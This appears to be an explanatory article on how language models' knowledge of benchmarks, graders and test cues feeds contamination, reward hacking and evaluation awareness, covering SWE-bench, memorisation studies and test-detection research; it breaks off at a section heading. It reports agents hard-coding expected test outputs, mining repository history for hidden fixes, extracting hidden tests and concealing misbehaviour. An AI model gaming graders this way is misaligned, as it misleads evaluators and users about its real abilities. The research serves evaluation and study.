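# How language models' knowledge of benchmarks feeds specification gaming

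## Benchmarks, graders and the shortcuts they leave open

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Language models learn from very large collections of text, much of it from the public web. That text includes papers that describe the benchmarks, the code that scores them and often the answers, so a model may have learned a good deal about a test before taking it. Specification gaming means satisfying the literal scoring rule without doing the intended task, and knowledge of how a test works can make that easier.

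AI companies use coding benchmark scores to promote new models, and their customers use the same scores to choose tools, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Safety decisions also depend on benchmark scores. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI lists the ability to complete software tasks unaided as a key component of a risk level in its safety framework.

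### The anatomy of SWE-bench

SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Anyone can read the paper on arXiv and download the code from GitHub and the data from Hugging Face. The *Quick Start Guide* gives the exact commands for downloading both. A public leaderboard compares the results of many AI coding systems.

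The tasks come from GitHub's own records. Users of a project report a bug or ask for a feature in an "issue", and a developer answers with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code that the project's maintainers can merge. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected some 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and threw out every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, each with these parts:

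| Part | Field in the dataset | What it holds | Does the agent receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue text | `problem_statement` | The bug report or feature request | Yes |
| Repository snapshot | `repo`, `base_commit` | The project as it stood before the fix | Yes |
| Reference solution, or "gold patch" | `patch` | The code change that the maintainers merged | No |
| Hidden tests | `test_patch` | The test changes that came with the fix | No |
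| Tests that must start passing | `FAIL_TO_PASS` | A list of test names | No |
| Tests that must keep passing | `PASS_TO_PASS` | A list of test names | No |

The question and its answer are thus in the same public record, and only the software that runs the test keeps them apart. The reference solution is a patch, a text file of lines to add and remove, and on average it changes about 33 lines in a project of 438,000. In 60% of the tasks, only one test has to start passing for the bug to count as fixed.

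A harness is the software that gives a model its task, tools and working environment, and collects the result for grading. SWE-bench publishes the part that does the grading. According to the *Evaluation Harness Reference*, this part prepares a container (a sealed-off software environment that behaves the same on any machine), applies the model's patch, runs the project's tests, decides whether the patch resolves the issue and writes a report. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* requires only three fields in a submission: the task's identifier, the model's name and the patch. The grader, the program that decides whether an answer passes, requires every test on both lists to pass and treats a missing test as a failure. It does not compare the patch with the reference solution or judge code quality.

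The value of a score therefore depends on how well the tests represent the task, and they often represent it badly. One SWE-bench issue reports that a function in the library scikit-learn ignores its `copy` argument, but the hidden test requires a deprecation warning whose exact wording the developers settled on in the pull request, which the agent never sees. OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to screen out such tasks, and in August 2024 released the remaining 500 as SWE-bench Verified. It stopped reporting scores on that set in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: models had memorised some of the reference solutions, and 59.4% of 138 closely audited tasks, chosen because a model often failed them, had serious flaws. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but five months later its *Separating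 signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too.

Flawed tests of this sort reward knowledge of the original project. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) found that 25 of the 98 graded milestones in SWE-Milestone, another coding benchmark, had a test that depended on a name or file path the task description neither stated nor implied. Units of code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable units without one. An agent that happens to reproduce the project's own names gains an advantage that has little to do with engineering skill.

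A second weakness is that a repository's history may contain the fix the model has to write. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues copied the 12 repositories with their full history, so that nobody could later break a task by rewriting it. In their own experiments, the models received the issue and some of the project's files as text and returned a patch, so they had no access to the history. The model tested today is usually an agent, meaning that it acts over many steps with tools such as a shell, a code editor or a web browser, and it works inside the repository, where it can reach the history. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research group guards against this by deleting all history later than the issue and cutting off network access.

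Newer benchmarks have the same parts, but fewer of them are public. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) has 100 tasks, of which only 24 are public. Each task has a sealed reference solution and its own grader. Nearly half of the 100 also come with extra patches, some lazy or adversarial, that the grader must classify correctly before release.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real continuation more likely. No one chooses which facts the model retains. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) lists four ways benchmark material can enter training data: web scrapers copy the benchmark's own files; blog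 posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups repeat the questions; fine-tuning datasets include similar questions and answers; and some developers add test items on purpose to raise their scores. SWE-bench is also exposed in another way, because it takes its tasks from open-source projects that many developers train on. A model can learn a fix from the project itself, in text that never mentions SWE-bench.

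In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the steps that led to a high score more likely. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers train coding agents on tasks built from real software repositories and treat a passing test suite as the reward. SWE-bench is set up in nearly the same way. The reward depends only on the test results, so an answer the model copied gets the same reward as one it worked out. Reinforcement learning mainly shapes a model's habits, while pretraining supplies most of its facts, but practice on thousands of graded tasks could also teach it where answers are usually found.

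### Gaming, contamination and awareness in one small task

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) did much to establish the term specification gaming in *Specification gaming*, where they compared it to a student copying another's homework for the mark. Reward hacking is specification gaming aimed at the signal that trains or scores a model, though usage varies. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats the two terms as synonyms, while *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for gaming during training and studies gaming in deployed models separately.

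*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), following Skalse and colleagues, formally defines a reward function as hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward. For a coding agent, the reward function might be the share of tests that pass, and the true reward the usefulness of the software. The reward function is hackable if some change in the agent's behaviour makes more tests pass but makes the software less useful.

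Contamination occurs when benchmark questions or answers appear in a model's training data or in material it can read during the test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Benchmark recognition is the narrower ability to identify which benchmark a task comes from.

Suppose the task is to write a function that counts the days between two dates, and the grader checks it on five pairs of dates. One model works out the calendar rules, including leap years, and passes. Another was trained on the exercise and its solution, and writes the solution from memory, which is a case of contamination. Its function is correct for every date and it has broken no rule, but the pass is little evidence that it could have written the function without having seen the solution.

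An agent games the specification if it finds the test file and writes a function that returns the five expected numbers for the tested inputs and zero for any other input. This is also reward hacking, because the agent is targeting the score. Specification gaming can happen without a score. If a user asks an agent to get rid of an error message, and the agent deletes the line that prints it without fixing the fault, the agent has satisfied only the wording of the request.

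Evaluation awareness may accompany any of these, including the honest solution. A model shows it by remarking in its written reasoning that the exercise looks like a test. OpenAI quotes such a remark from GPT-5.2's reasoning on a SWE-bench Verified task: "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

Contamination and gaming overlap when an agent looks up the answer during a test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a similar distinction to classify the cheating in its own test logs. "Solution contamination" covers models that found information revealing the solution, for instance by looking up a newer version of the code. "Grader gaming" covers models that exploited a gap in the automatic scoring, for instance by adding logic that served only the tests. *AI Finds A Way* instead groups cases by remedy: rewriting the scoring rule when it is wrong, or closing off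 the environment when the rule is reasonable but the environment is too loose. The date exercise has both faults, because five fixed pairs are a weak scoring rule and a readable test file leaves the environment too loose.

### Three kinds of knowledge and three conditions

What a model knows about tests comes in three kinds, and they have different origins and different remedies.

*Item knowledge* is knowledge of particular benchmark questions and answers, such as the text of one SWE-bench issue and the code that fixed it. It can raise a model's score without any specification gaming.

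*Benchmark knowledge* is what a model knows about a particular benchmark's files, paper and scoring rule. A model might know that SWE-bench takes its tasks from merged pull requests, that the Hugging Face dataset stores the reference solution in a field named `patch`, and that a task counts as solved when the tests in two lists pass. An agent with a web browser can use these facts to look up a solution it doesn't already know.

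*Grading knowledge* is general knowledge of how people write tests and graders. For example, test files usually have "test" in their names, a grader may check only a final status code, and a repository's later history may contain the fix. A developer can try to filter a benchmark's files out of the training data, but working programmers know these general facts about grading, so it would be hard to remove them without also harming the model's ability to program.

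Gui's experiment shows that knowledge of grading can lead models to seek shortcuts even when they have no memory of the particular problems. It used problems that the models had not seen, in an environment that could not leak the answer. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answer, mostly on the hardest problems. The agents searched the repository's history for the original fix, then the database where the version-control program Git stores its files, and then the file system for a newer copy of the source or for hidden tests. Gui's explanation is that the models learned this habit in reinforcement learning environments that leaked answers.

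To game a specification, a model must know of a shortcut, be able to reach it, and be disposed to take it. It can discover the shortcut during the task. For example, an agent that lists a folder's contents and sees a file of expected outputs needs no prior knowledge of any benchmark. A case of gaming therefore does not by itself show that anything the model learned beforehand played a part.

The test designer mostly controls which shortcuts a model can reach. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, notes that the ability to run code gives agents many new, unintended ways to solve a task. Epoch AI's precautions remove two of them without changing the model. Gui's hardened environment also blocked shortcuts without changing the model, and attempts to use them continued even though they could not succeed.

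A model's disposition to cheat is harder to determine. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and inferred that the details of each model's training matter a great deal. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, believes that prompts and the exact task wording can also change how often a model cheats.

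### What evaluators count as cheating

METR and AISI both use the word "cheating", with slightly different meanings. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In one of METR's examples, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

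AISI defines cheating as an action that falls outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule, and that the model takes to reach a goal by a shortcut the task was not meant to permit. The emphasis on scope suits the tests AISI was analysing, in which the model has to break into a simulated computer system. Because hacking is the assignment, only the scope and the rules separate a legitimate attack from an attack on the machine that runs the test. AISI's definition also plainly covers failed attempts. METR's refers to an improved result, but in practice METR also tracks attempts.

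Neither definition requires an intent to deceive. Under AISI's, the model acts "in order to achieve a goal", but the goal may be only to finish the task, and AISI states that the label does not necessarily imply deceptive intent. A definition that required intent would be hard to apply to AISI's results. The models often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning, and when asked about it afterwards, they often described the action as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

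Evaluators also have a more basic reason to leave motive aside: a test is meant to show what the model can do, and a pass obtained through a shortcut is misleading about that whatever the motive. METR accordingly lists "concealing misbehavior" separately from cheating among GPT-5.6 Sol's tendencies. In the date exercise, an agent that read the test file, stored the five numbers and said so in a comment would have deceived nobody, but its pass would still not show whether it can write the function.

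## What pretraining teaches a model about benchmarks

### How benchmark text enters the training data

A benchmark's official files are the easiest source of contamination to control, because developers know where the files are and can leave them out of the training data. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, call contamination from copies elsewhere on the web "nearly impossible to control". Licences offer only partial protection. Hugging Face, for example, was hosting copies of OntoNotes and CoNLL-2003, two language datasets whose licences forbid this.

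Papers and leaderboards, like blog posts and solution write-ups, describe a benchmark or contain pieces of it. A paper usually prints a few sample questions and explains the scoring. A leaderboard page shows the benchmark's name alongside its metric and best-scoring systems. Some projects publish everything. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (Hasan, Babar and colleagues, 2025) notes that HELM, a suite of tests from Stanford University, puts its datasets, metrics and code online along with its leaderboard.

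Forum threads may discuss a benchmark question without naming the benchmark. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of ornithologists debating the answer to a benchmark question about hummingbirds. It also mentions blog posts that reprint a model's reasoning on benchmark problems. Later models can then be trained on that reasoning.

Some of the text that teaches a model about a benchmark is older than the benchmark. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) points out that SQuAD, a reading test, draws on Wikipedia, and that MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, draws on professional exams. If a model's training data contains those sources, it contains part of the test. The same is true of training data that contains the code and release notes of the 12 projects used in SWE-bench.

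Reddy and Karmakar ran a web search for each of 513 MMLU questions to see how much of the benchmark is online. The correct answer appeared in the results for 25.3% of them. For 13.8%, the results also contained more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. Neither figure measures how much of MMLU is in a model's training data, because a developer may have left those pages out, and a short answer can appear on many pages unrelated to the test.

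### Why exact-match filters miss so much

Developers have mostly looked for contamination by searching for exact overlap. A typical filter splits each benchmark question into sequences of consecutive words, called n-grams, and flags any training document that contains one of them. OpenAI used long sequences, such as 13 words, for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and most later developers adopted similar methods.

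Suppose a test includes the question "Which gas makes up most of the air we breathe at sea level?" The question is 13 words long, so a filter that looks for shared 13-word sequences catches only a complete copy. A quiz site that asks readers to name the main component of Earth's atmosphere teaches the same answer but shares no three-word sequence with the question. A French translation shares none either. Matching shorter sequences catches more rewordings but also flags more unrelated text, and no sequence length catches the translation. Even long sequences produce false alarms, because a benchmark that quotes Wikipedia can cause the filter to flag the original Wikipedia article.

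Code is also difficult to filter because a merged fix becomes part of the project. A filter that removed every SWE-bench reference solution would also remove working source files from Django, a popular web framework and one of the benchmark's 12 projects. A developer who wants a model to be good at Django has little reason to use such a filter.

If a model has memorised a question's wording, rewording it should lower the model's score. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions and gave both versions to six models. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4%, but the change varied widely between models. Llama-3.3-70B lost 13.6 points, while GPT-4o gained 8.9 on questions it had reworded itself. With only 100 questions, some of this is noise. The experiment did not include translations, although the paper lists them as a form of contamination.

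### Testing a model for memorised questions

Outside researchers can rarely inspect a company's training data, so they must infer its contents from the model's output. In 2023, Golchin and Surdeanu published a method that gives a model the first part of a benchmark item and asks for the rest. One prompt names the dataset and the split (the portion used for training or for testing) and asks for an exact match. A second asks for a completion without naming the dataset. In one example from WNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the item begins with a dog chasing a cat up a tree. When the prompt named the dataset, GPT-4 completed the item word for word: "The cat waited at the top." Without the name, it wrote a different sentence with much the same meaning.

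The researchers tested each model on ten random items from each split, and counted the split as contaminated if the model reproduced one item exactly or two almost exactly. GPT-4 met this standard on the test or validation items of three of the seven datasets. GPT-4 also judged the completions, and its verdicts agreed with those of two human experts on 27 of 28 combinations of model and split. This agreement shows that GPT-4 could recognise a match, but not that the experts were right about the training data, which they had not seen either. In a separate, more direct check, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on items from three datasets, and the method then detected all three.

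A simpler test is to ask the model for a canary string, a unique code that a benchmark's creators put in its files so that developers can find those files in their training data and remove them. The practice began in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. If a model can recite the code, at least one document containing it stayed in the training data. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the BIG-bench string, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 later did too.

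A recited canary is good evidence that a model has read something connected with benchmarks, but not that it has read the questions. The BIG-bench canary also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation, and other benchmarks include it in their own canaries, so a model could learn it without seeing a single BIG-bench task. Another post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, infers from the recital that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data, which is more than the evidence supports. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google does not filter by canary, but instead looks for the text of benchmark questions, whether or not a canary is present.

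Oren and colleagues designed a test with a known rate of false alarms, based on the order of a benchmark's questions. In many datasets that order is arbitrary. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so a tester can compare the probability of the whole test file in its published order with its probability after shuffling. A model that has memorised the file will tend to assign a higher probability to the published order, which a model that has never seen the file should not do systematically.

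The tester makes *m* random shuffles and counts the number, *k*, that the model finds more probable than the published order. The test statistic is

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

Adding one to both numbers includes the published order among the orders compared. p is the chance that the published order would rank at least this high if the model had never seen the file.

For example, a tester might compare the published order of a four-question test, A, B, C, D, with nine shuffles of it. Probabilities of long texts are tiny, so testers use their logarithms, where a number closer to zero means a more probable text. If the published order scores −200 and all nine shuffles score between −204 and −211, then k = 0 and p = 1/10 = 0.1. If three of the shuffles score above −200, then k = 3 and p = 4/10, which is no evidence of contamination. The lowest possible p is 0.1 with nine shuffles and 0.01 with 99,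 and reaching one in a billion would take about a billion shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also devised a version that needs less computation, which divides the file into blocks and checks whether the published order scores higher than the average shuffle consistently from block to block.

They tried both versions on a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained on data containing ten planted test sets. The tests detected every set that appeared ten or more times and none that appeared once, and in further trials the detection threshold was about four copies. They then examined several open models of the time, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks and found little sign of widespread copying.

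The ordering test is still unusual in offering a statistical guarantee, but it suits today's coding benchmarks badly. It detects a verbatim copy of the dataset file, but a model can learn a SWE-bench fix from Django's repository without seeing that file. The guarantee fails if the published order is not arbitrary, for instance because the items are numbered in sequence. The tester also needs the model's probabilities, not just its answers.

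Later researchers have mostly returned to questioning the model, with harder questions. Reddy and Karmakar give a model an MMLU question, tell it which option is correct, hide one of the wrong options and ask for the missing text. Knowledge of the subject helps little, because many different wrong answers would fit. On average, six models reproduced the hidden option exactly in 14.2% of cases. The paper's headline figure of 72.5% also counts partial matches and a second task, in which the model fills in one missing word of the question. A model can often guess that word from context without having seen the question before, so the 14.2% is the more reliable sign of memory.

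### What models remember of SWE-bench

Finding that a model has memorised test items does not show how much they contribute to its score. They can account for all of it. Hasan and colleagues deliberately trained very small models on the public test questions of nine parts of HELM. One model with 23 million parameters scored 82.8% on MMLU, while the best model on the leaderboard scored 80.9%. It scored zero on OpenBookQA, the part of HELM they had left out. Guessing would have scored higher on this multiple-choice test, so the model probably had not even learned to answer in the required form. Ordinary pretraining is far less concentrated on test questions, and the resulting models also have real abilities, so the contribution of memory is harder to isolate.

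Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tried to isolate it by withholding what a model should need. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the name of a project and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. The models could not see the code or even a list of files. An answer counted only if it exactly matched a file path in the reference solution. The researchers then repeated the exercise with other tasks: 200 from the part of SWE-bench outside the Verified set, 217 mostly newer ones from the same 12 projects, and 245 from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. Four of the ten models show the pattern:

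| Source of the tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60% | 73% | 63% | 76% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 59% | 71% | 57% | 69% |
| Newer tasks, same projects | 44% | 56% | 43% | 59% |
| Seven other projects | 47% | 56% | 47% | 55% |

Some issues reveal the answer by quoting a file path or an import statement. The gap remained without those issues: o3 found the right file for 70% of the Verified tasks, 50% of the newer tasks and 47% of the tasks from other projects.

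A model can name the right file without remembering the task. An experienced Django developer could often do so from the issue alone, and so could a model that has read a lot of Django code, so comparisons with other tasks are needed to help separate memory from familiarity. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised particular tasks and have also learned the conventions of the 12 projects. Their figures support the first conclusion better than the second. If familiarity with the projects were the main advantage, newer tasks from those projects should be easier than tasks from elsewhere, but they were about equally hard. The comparison with outside projects is also weakened by the possibility that some of them have more files to choose from.

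In two further experiments, models had to write code. In the first, the researchers deleted from a file the functions that the reference solution changes, and asked the model to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the model's version also occurred in the real one (a token is a word or a fragment of one). For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on the newer tasks and 13.9% on outside projects. In the second, models saw only the lines before a fix and had to write what came next. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. The second experiment is weaker evidence, because a one-line change can be easy to guess and the researchers did not repeat it on unfamiliar tasks.

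### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI abandoned the benchmark because of flawed tests and memorised solutions, and each problem made the other worse. It audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each task. In 35.5% of these tasks, the tests required a particular implementation detail and so rejected other correct solutions. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the task description did not mention.

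The tests for one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the original pull request fixed three issues, and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one. A model that remembers the original pull request for either task has the information missing from the description, which other solvers lack.

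OpenAI saw this happen with GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The test for one of them requires a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description does not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, as Django's release notes show. The model drew on what it knew about Django, as a human expert might, and that knowledge helped it pass the flawed test. Nothing suggests that it was trying to cheat.

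To find out how far the problem extended, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the set. GPT-5 had the description, the reference solution and the tests, and could try different approaches over 15 turns. One judge model rated how much new detail each answer contained, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models produced such cases:

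- GPT-5.2, given part of a sentence from the issue, wrote the condition that the real fix had added to Django's login code.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's identifier to reproduce details of the issue and the fix, including the line numbers.

OpenAI's published examples show that the problem affected all three companies' models, but OpenAI did not report what share of the tasks each had memorised. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, and no model recited a complete reference solution from it.

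In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), human experts divided each issue in SWE-bench Verified into pieces and revealed them one at a time, from general to specific. After each round, they checked whether the model had produced any correct detail that was not yet in the prompt. Every model tested did so for more than 65% of the tasks. That figure includes naming the right file, which may reflect only general knowledge of the project. For more than 18% of the tasks, the models recalled lines of the fix or details of the tests, which is much harder to explain without exposure to the solution.

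The researchers then disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting some of it without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The software translated the agent's commands back into the original names, so the bug and the tests stayed the same. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. GPT-5.1 went from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation.

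Most of the drop came from renaming, which on its own lowered the scores of the three models tested this way by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0. The agents also spent much longer exploring the code. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the familiar names and 217 with the disguised ones to arrive at the same fix.

The disguise might make the work harder even for someone who had never seen Django, because a programmer can guess roughly what the code does from the name `QuerySet` but not from `LedgerSuite`. Chen and colleagues checked this with 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them with or without the disguise. This is some evidence that the disguise doesn't itself make tasks harder, but 17.27% is only about 19 tasks. If the disguise had reduced the model's successes by the same proportion as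 on SWE-bench Verified, the difference would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

### Knowing about a test without knowing its answers

All of these experiments test for item knowledge or familiarity with a project. A model could show neither and still have benchmark knowledge, which is harder to filter out because the documents that contain it may not include any of the benchmark's questions.

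Researchers have sometimes found signs that a model knows about a dataset while looking for something else. For comparison, Golchin and Surdeanu used an early method of asking a chatbot to reproduce the first items of a dataset. If the chatbot described the data format or gave identifiers but not the items themselves, the result counted as "suspicious". GPT-4's results were "suspicious" for all 14 dataset splits. Golchin and Surdeanu treated this as a failure of the method, and suspected that safety filters had stopped GPT-4 from reciting copyrighted text. Still, a "suspicious" result means that the model showed knowledge of the dataset without showing that it knew the contents.

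GPT-5.2's remark that hidden tests would check the new behaviour is another such trace. SWE-bench uses hidden tests, but so do most environments in which companies train coding agents. The model could therefore have learned to expect them during reinforcement learning, without reading anything about SWE-bench.

Facts about a benchmark can affect a model's behaviour only if the model uses them when the prompt does not mention them. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) call this ability out-of-context reasoning in *Taken out of context*. By their definition, it occurs when a training document influences the model's answer to a prompt even though the connection between the two is not obvious and takes understanding to see. They were particularly concerned that a model might train on papers and code describing a safety test, later encounter the test unlabelled, and use what it had learned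 to pass.

The researchers fine-tuned models, or trained them further, on a small set of texts about invented chatbots, with statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". The texts included no examples of Pangolin's answers. The researchers then asked the models how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. To answer correctly, a model had to connect Latent AI with Pangolin and Pangolin with German, then reply in German, without first reasoning in writing.

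The models failed at first, when the researchers repeated the same sentences about each chatbot, but began to succeed when each chatbot was described in 300 different ways. They could then follow a description when the prompt named the chatbot, and had partial success when it gave only the company. Larger models did better. The researchers also produced a toy case of reward hacking that depended on facts the model had only read about.

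A well-known benchmark has a paper, a website, a code repository and many blog posts, each describing it in different words. Exact-match filters miss these paraphrases, and in Berglund and colleagues' experiment, paraphrases like these allowed a model to act on a fact. If an obscure benchmark has only one page of documentation, a model may be able to recite a sentence from it without being able to use the information.

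Later studies have extended the finding, with mixed results. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarises two of them. Treutlein and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model can piece together a fact from many training examples that don't individually reveal it. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to choose risky options could describe themselves as risky, although the training data contained only the choices.

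Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, ran the chatbot experiment in reverse. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots, then showed them sample replies and asked for the chatbot's name. This is closer to recognising a benchmark from one of its tasks. Only GPT-4o succeeded, and only with Pangolin, which replies in German, an obvious clue. It could not identify the chatbot that gives wrong yes-or-no answers or the one that favours words beginning with a vowel. In a second experiment, GPT-4o learned the vowel habit more fully from training examples if it had already been trained on a description of it. Such descriptions can therefore make a behaviour easier to train, even when the model cannot name the chatbot it is imitating.

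Applying these results to benchmarks requires some caution. Berglund and colleagues taught their models a handful of facts through concentrated fine-tuning, whereas in pretraining, facts about a benchmark are scattered across an enormous amount of other text. However, they tested GPT-3 and LLaMA-1, which are now very old and had to answer without written reasoning. A current agent can reason in writing, which should make it easier to connect a familiar-looking task to a fact about its grader.

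Few studies measure benchmark knowledge directly. Golchin and Surdeanu mention "metadata contamination" as a separate type of contamination, but their method does not distinguish it from the other types. A direct test could quiz a model, without web access, on how particular benchmarks store their answers and determine what passes. It should include questions about benchmarks newer than the model to show how much a model can get right by guessing, since some details are easier to guess than others. Many programmers would guess that a dataset of bug fixes has a field called `patch`, but far fewer would guess `FAIL_TO_PASS`.

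## How models recognise the test they are taking

A model can use what it has read about a benchmark only if it connects the task with that reading. The prompt seldom includes the benchmark's name, so the model has to infer the connection from the rest of the material. It may infer only that it is taking a test, or it may also work out what the test measures, such as honesty or hacking skill, or recognise the particular benchmark. A model can do one of these without the others. It might correctly take a strange scenario for a test but misjudge its purpose, or recognise a well-known maths problem that a real student has pasted in as homework.

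### Cues in the task

Benchmark tasks differ from ordinary requests in many small ways, but few of the differences are conclusive:

| Cue | Example | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Task wording | Complete, tidy instructions with no small talk or follow-up questions | An automated system, such as an email sorter, is sending the requests |
| File layout | The project sits in a folder called `/testbed`, as in SWE-bench's containers | A developer has reused the benchmark's setup |
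| Artificial detail | An engineer plans to replace the model, and the model finds emails about his affair | The user is writing fiction |
| Flag format | The agent must find a string such as `flag{...}` | A student is practising for a hacking competition |
| Scoring instructions | The final answer must go in a box or on the last line | Another program has to read the answer |
| Question style | A graduate-level science question with four options | Someone is revising for an exam |

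Some cues are more specific than others. A flag suggests some kind of security exercise, while `/testbed` together with an old Django issue points to SWE-bench.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) traces the first reported case of evaluation awareness to Claude 3 Opus in 2024. Anthropic had hidden an out-of-place sentence in a long text and asked the model about it. The model answered and added that someone might have inserted the sentence "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

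How much each cue contributes is still unclear, and models also respond to features that have nothing to do with testing. Li and colleagues had six models judge whether records of genuine coding sessions were tests. In each session, a user had worked with one of the same six models. Every judge was least likely to label a session a test if the assistant was Claude Opus 4.5. Most of this effect came from the assistant's writing style, not from what users had asked it to do. The effect persisted even after the judging model had rewritten up to nine of the last messages.

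The wording of the question also affects the answer. On tasks from a small version of SWE-bench and from GDPval, a benchmark of realistic office work, GPT-5.4 almost always said the task came from a test when asked about its origin. When asked whether the task was meant to get practical work done or to measure the model, it chose measurement at most 5% of the time. Both answers are defensible because these benchmarks are built from real work.

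### Telling tests from ordinary use

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) were the first to measure this ability systematically. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, including public benchmarks, real conversations and logs of working agents, and asked nine models whether each transcript came from an evaluation.

The AUC, or area under the curve, summarises the answers in one number. It is the probability that the model gives a higher "test" score to a randomly chosen test than to a randomly chosen piece of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

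Suppose a model scores three tests at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and two real conversations at 0.4 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a test with a conversation. The test has the higher score in every pair except 0.3 and 0.4, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the nine models, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with a human baseline of 0.92. The best AUC on agent transcripts was 0.95. These transcripts include the files, tools and error messages the agent encountered, so they offer far more cues than a single question.

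Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 new transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They compiled 20 questions, four from the earlier study and 16 new, such as whether a wrong answer would probably harm anyone in the real world. For each model, they then picked the combination of up to five questions that best showed its ability to tell tests from real use. A transcript's score was the share of those questions to which the model gave the answer that indicated a test.

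AUCs for the 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each company did best: Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.87 and GPT-5.4 0.83. Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Part of Anthropic's improvement from 0.76 to 0.89 may be due to model size, because Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored lowest, is a small model.

The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 in one and 0.76 in the other. The choice of transcripts and questions therefore affects the score about as much as a new generation of models does. The mix of transcripts in the later study may also have made the task easier. Agent logs made up 44% of the real-use transcripts but only 24% of the tests, many of which were short questions. A model could have gained some accuracy just by guessing that short questions were tests.

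### False alarms

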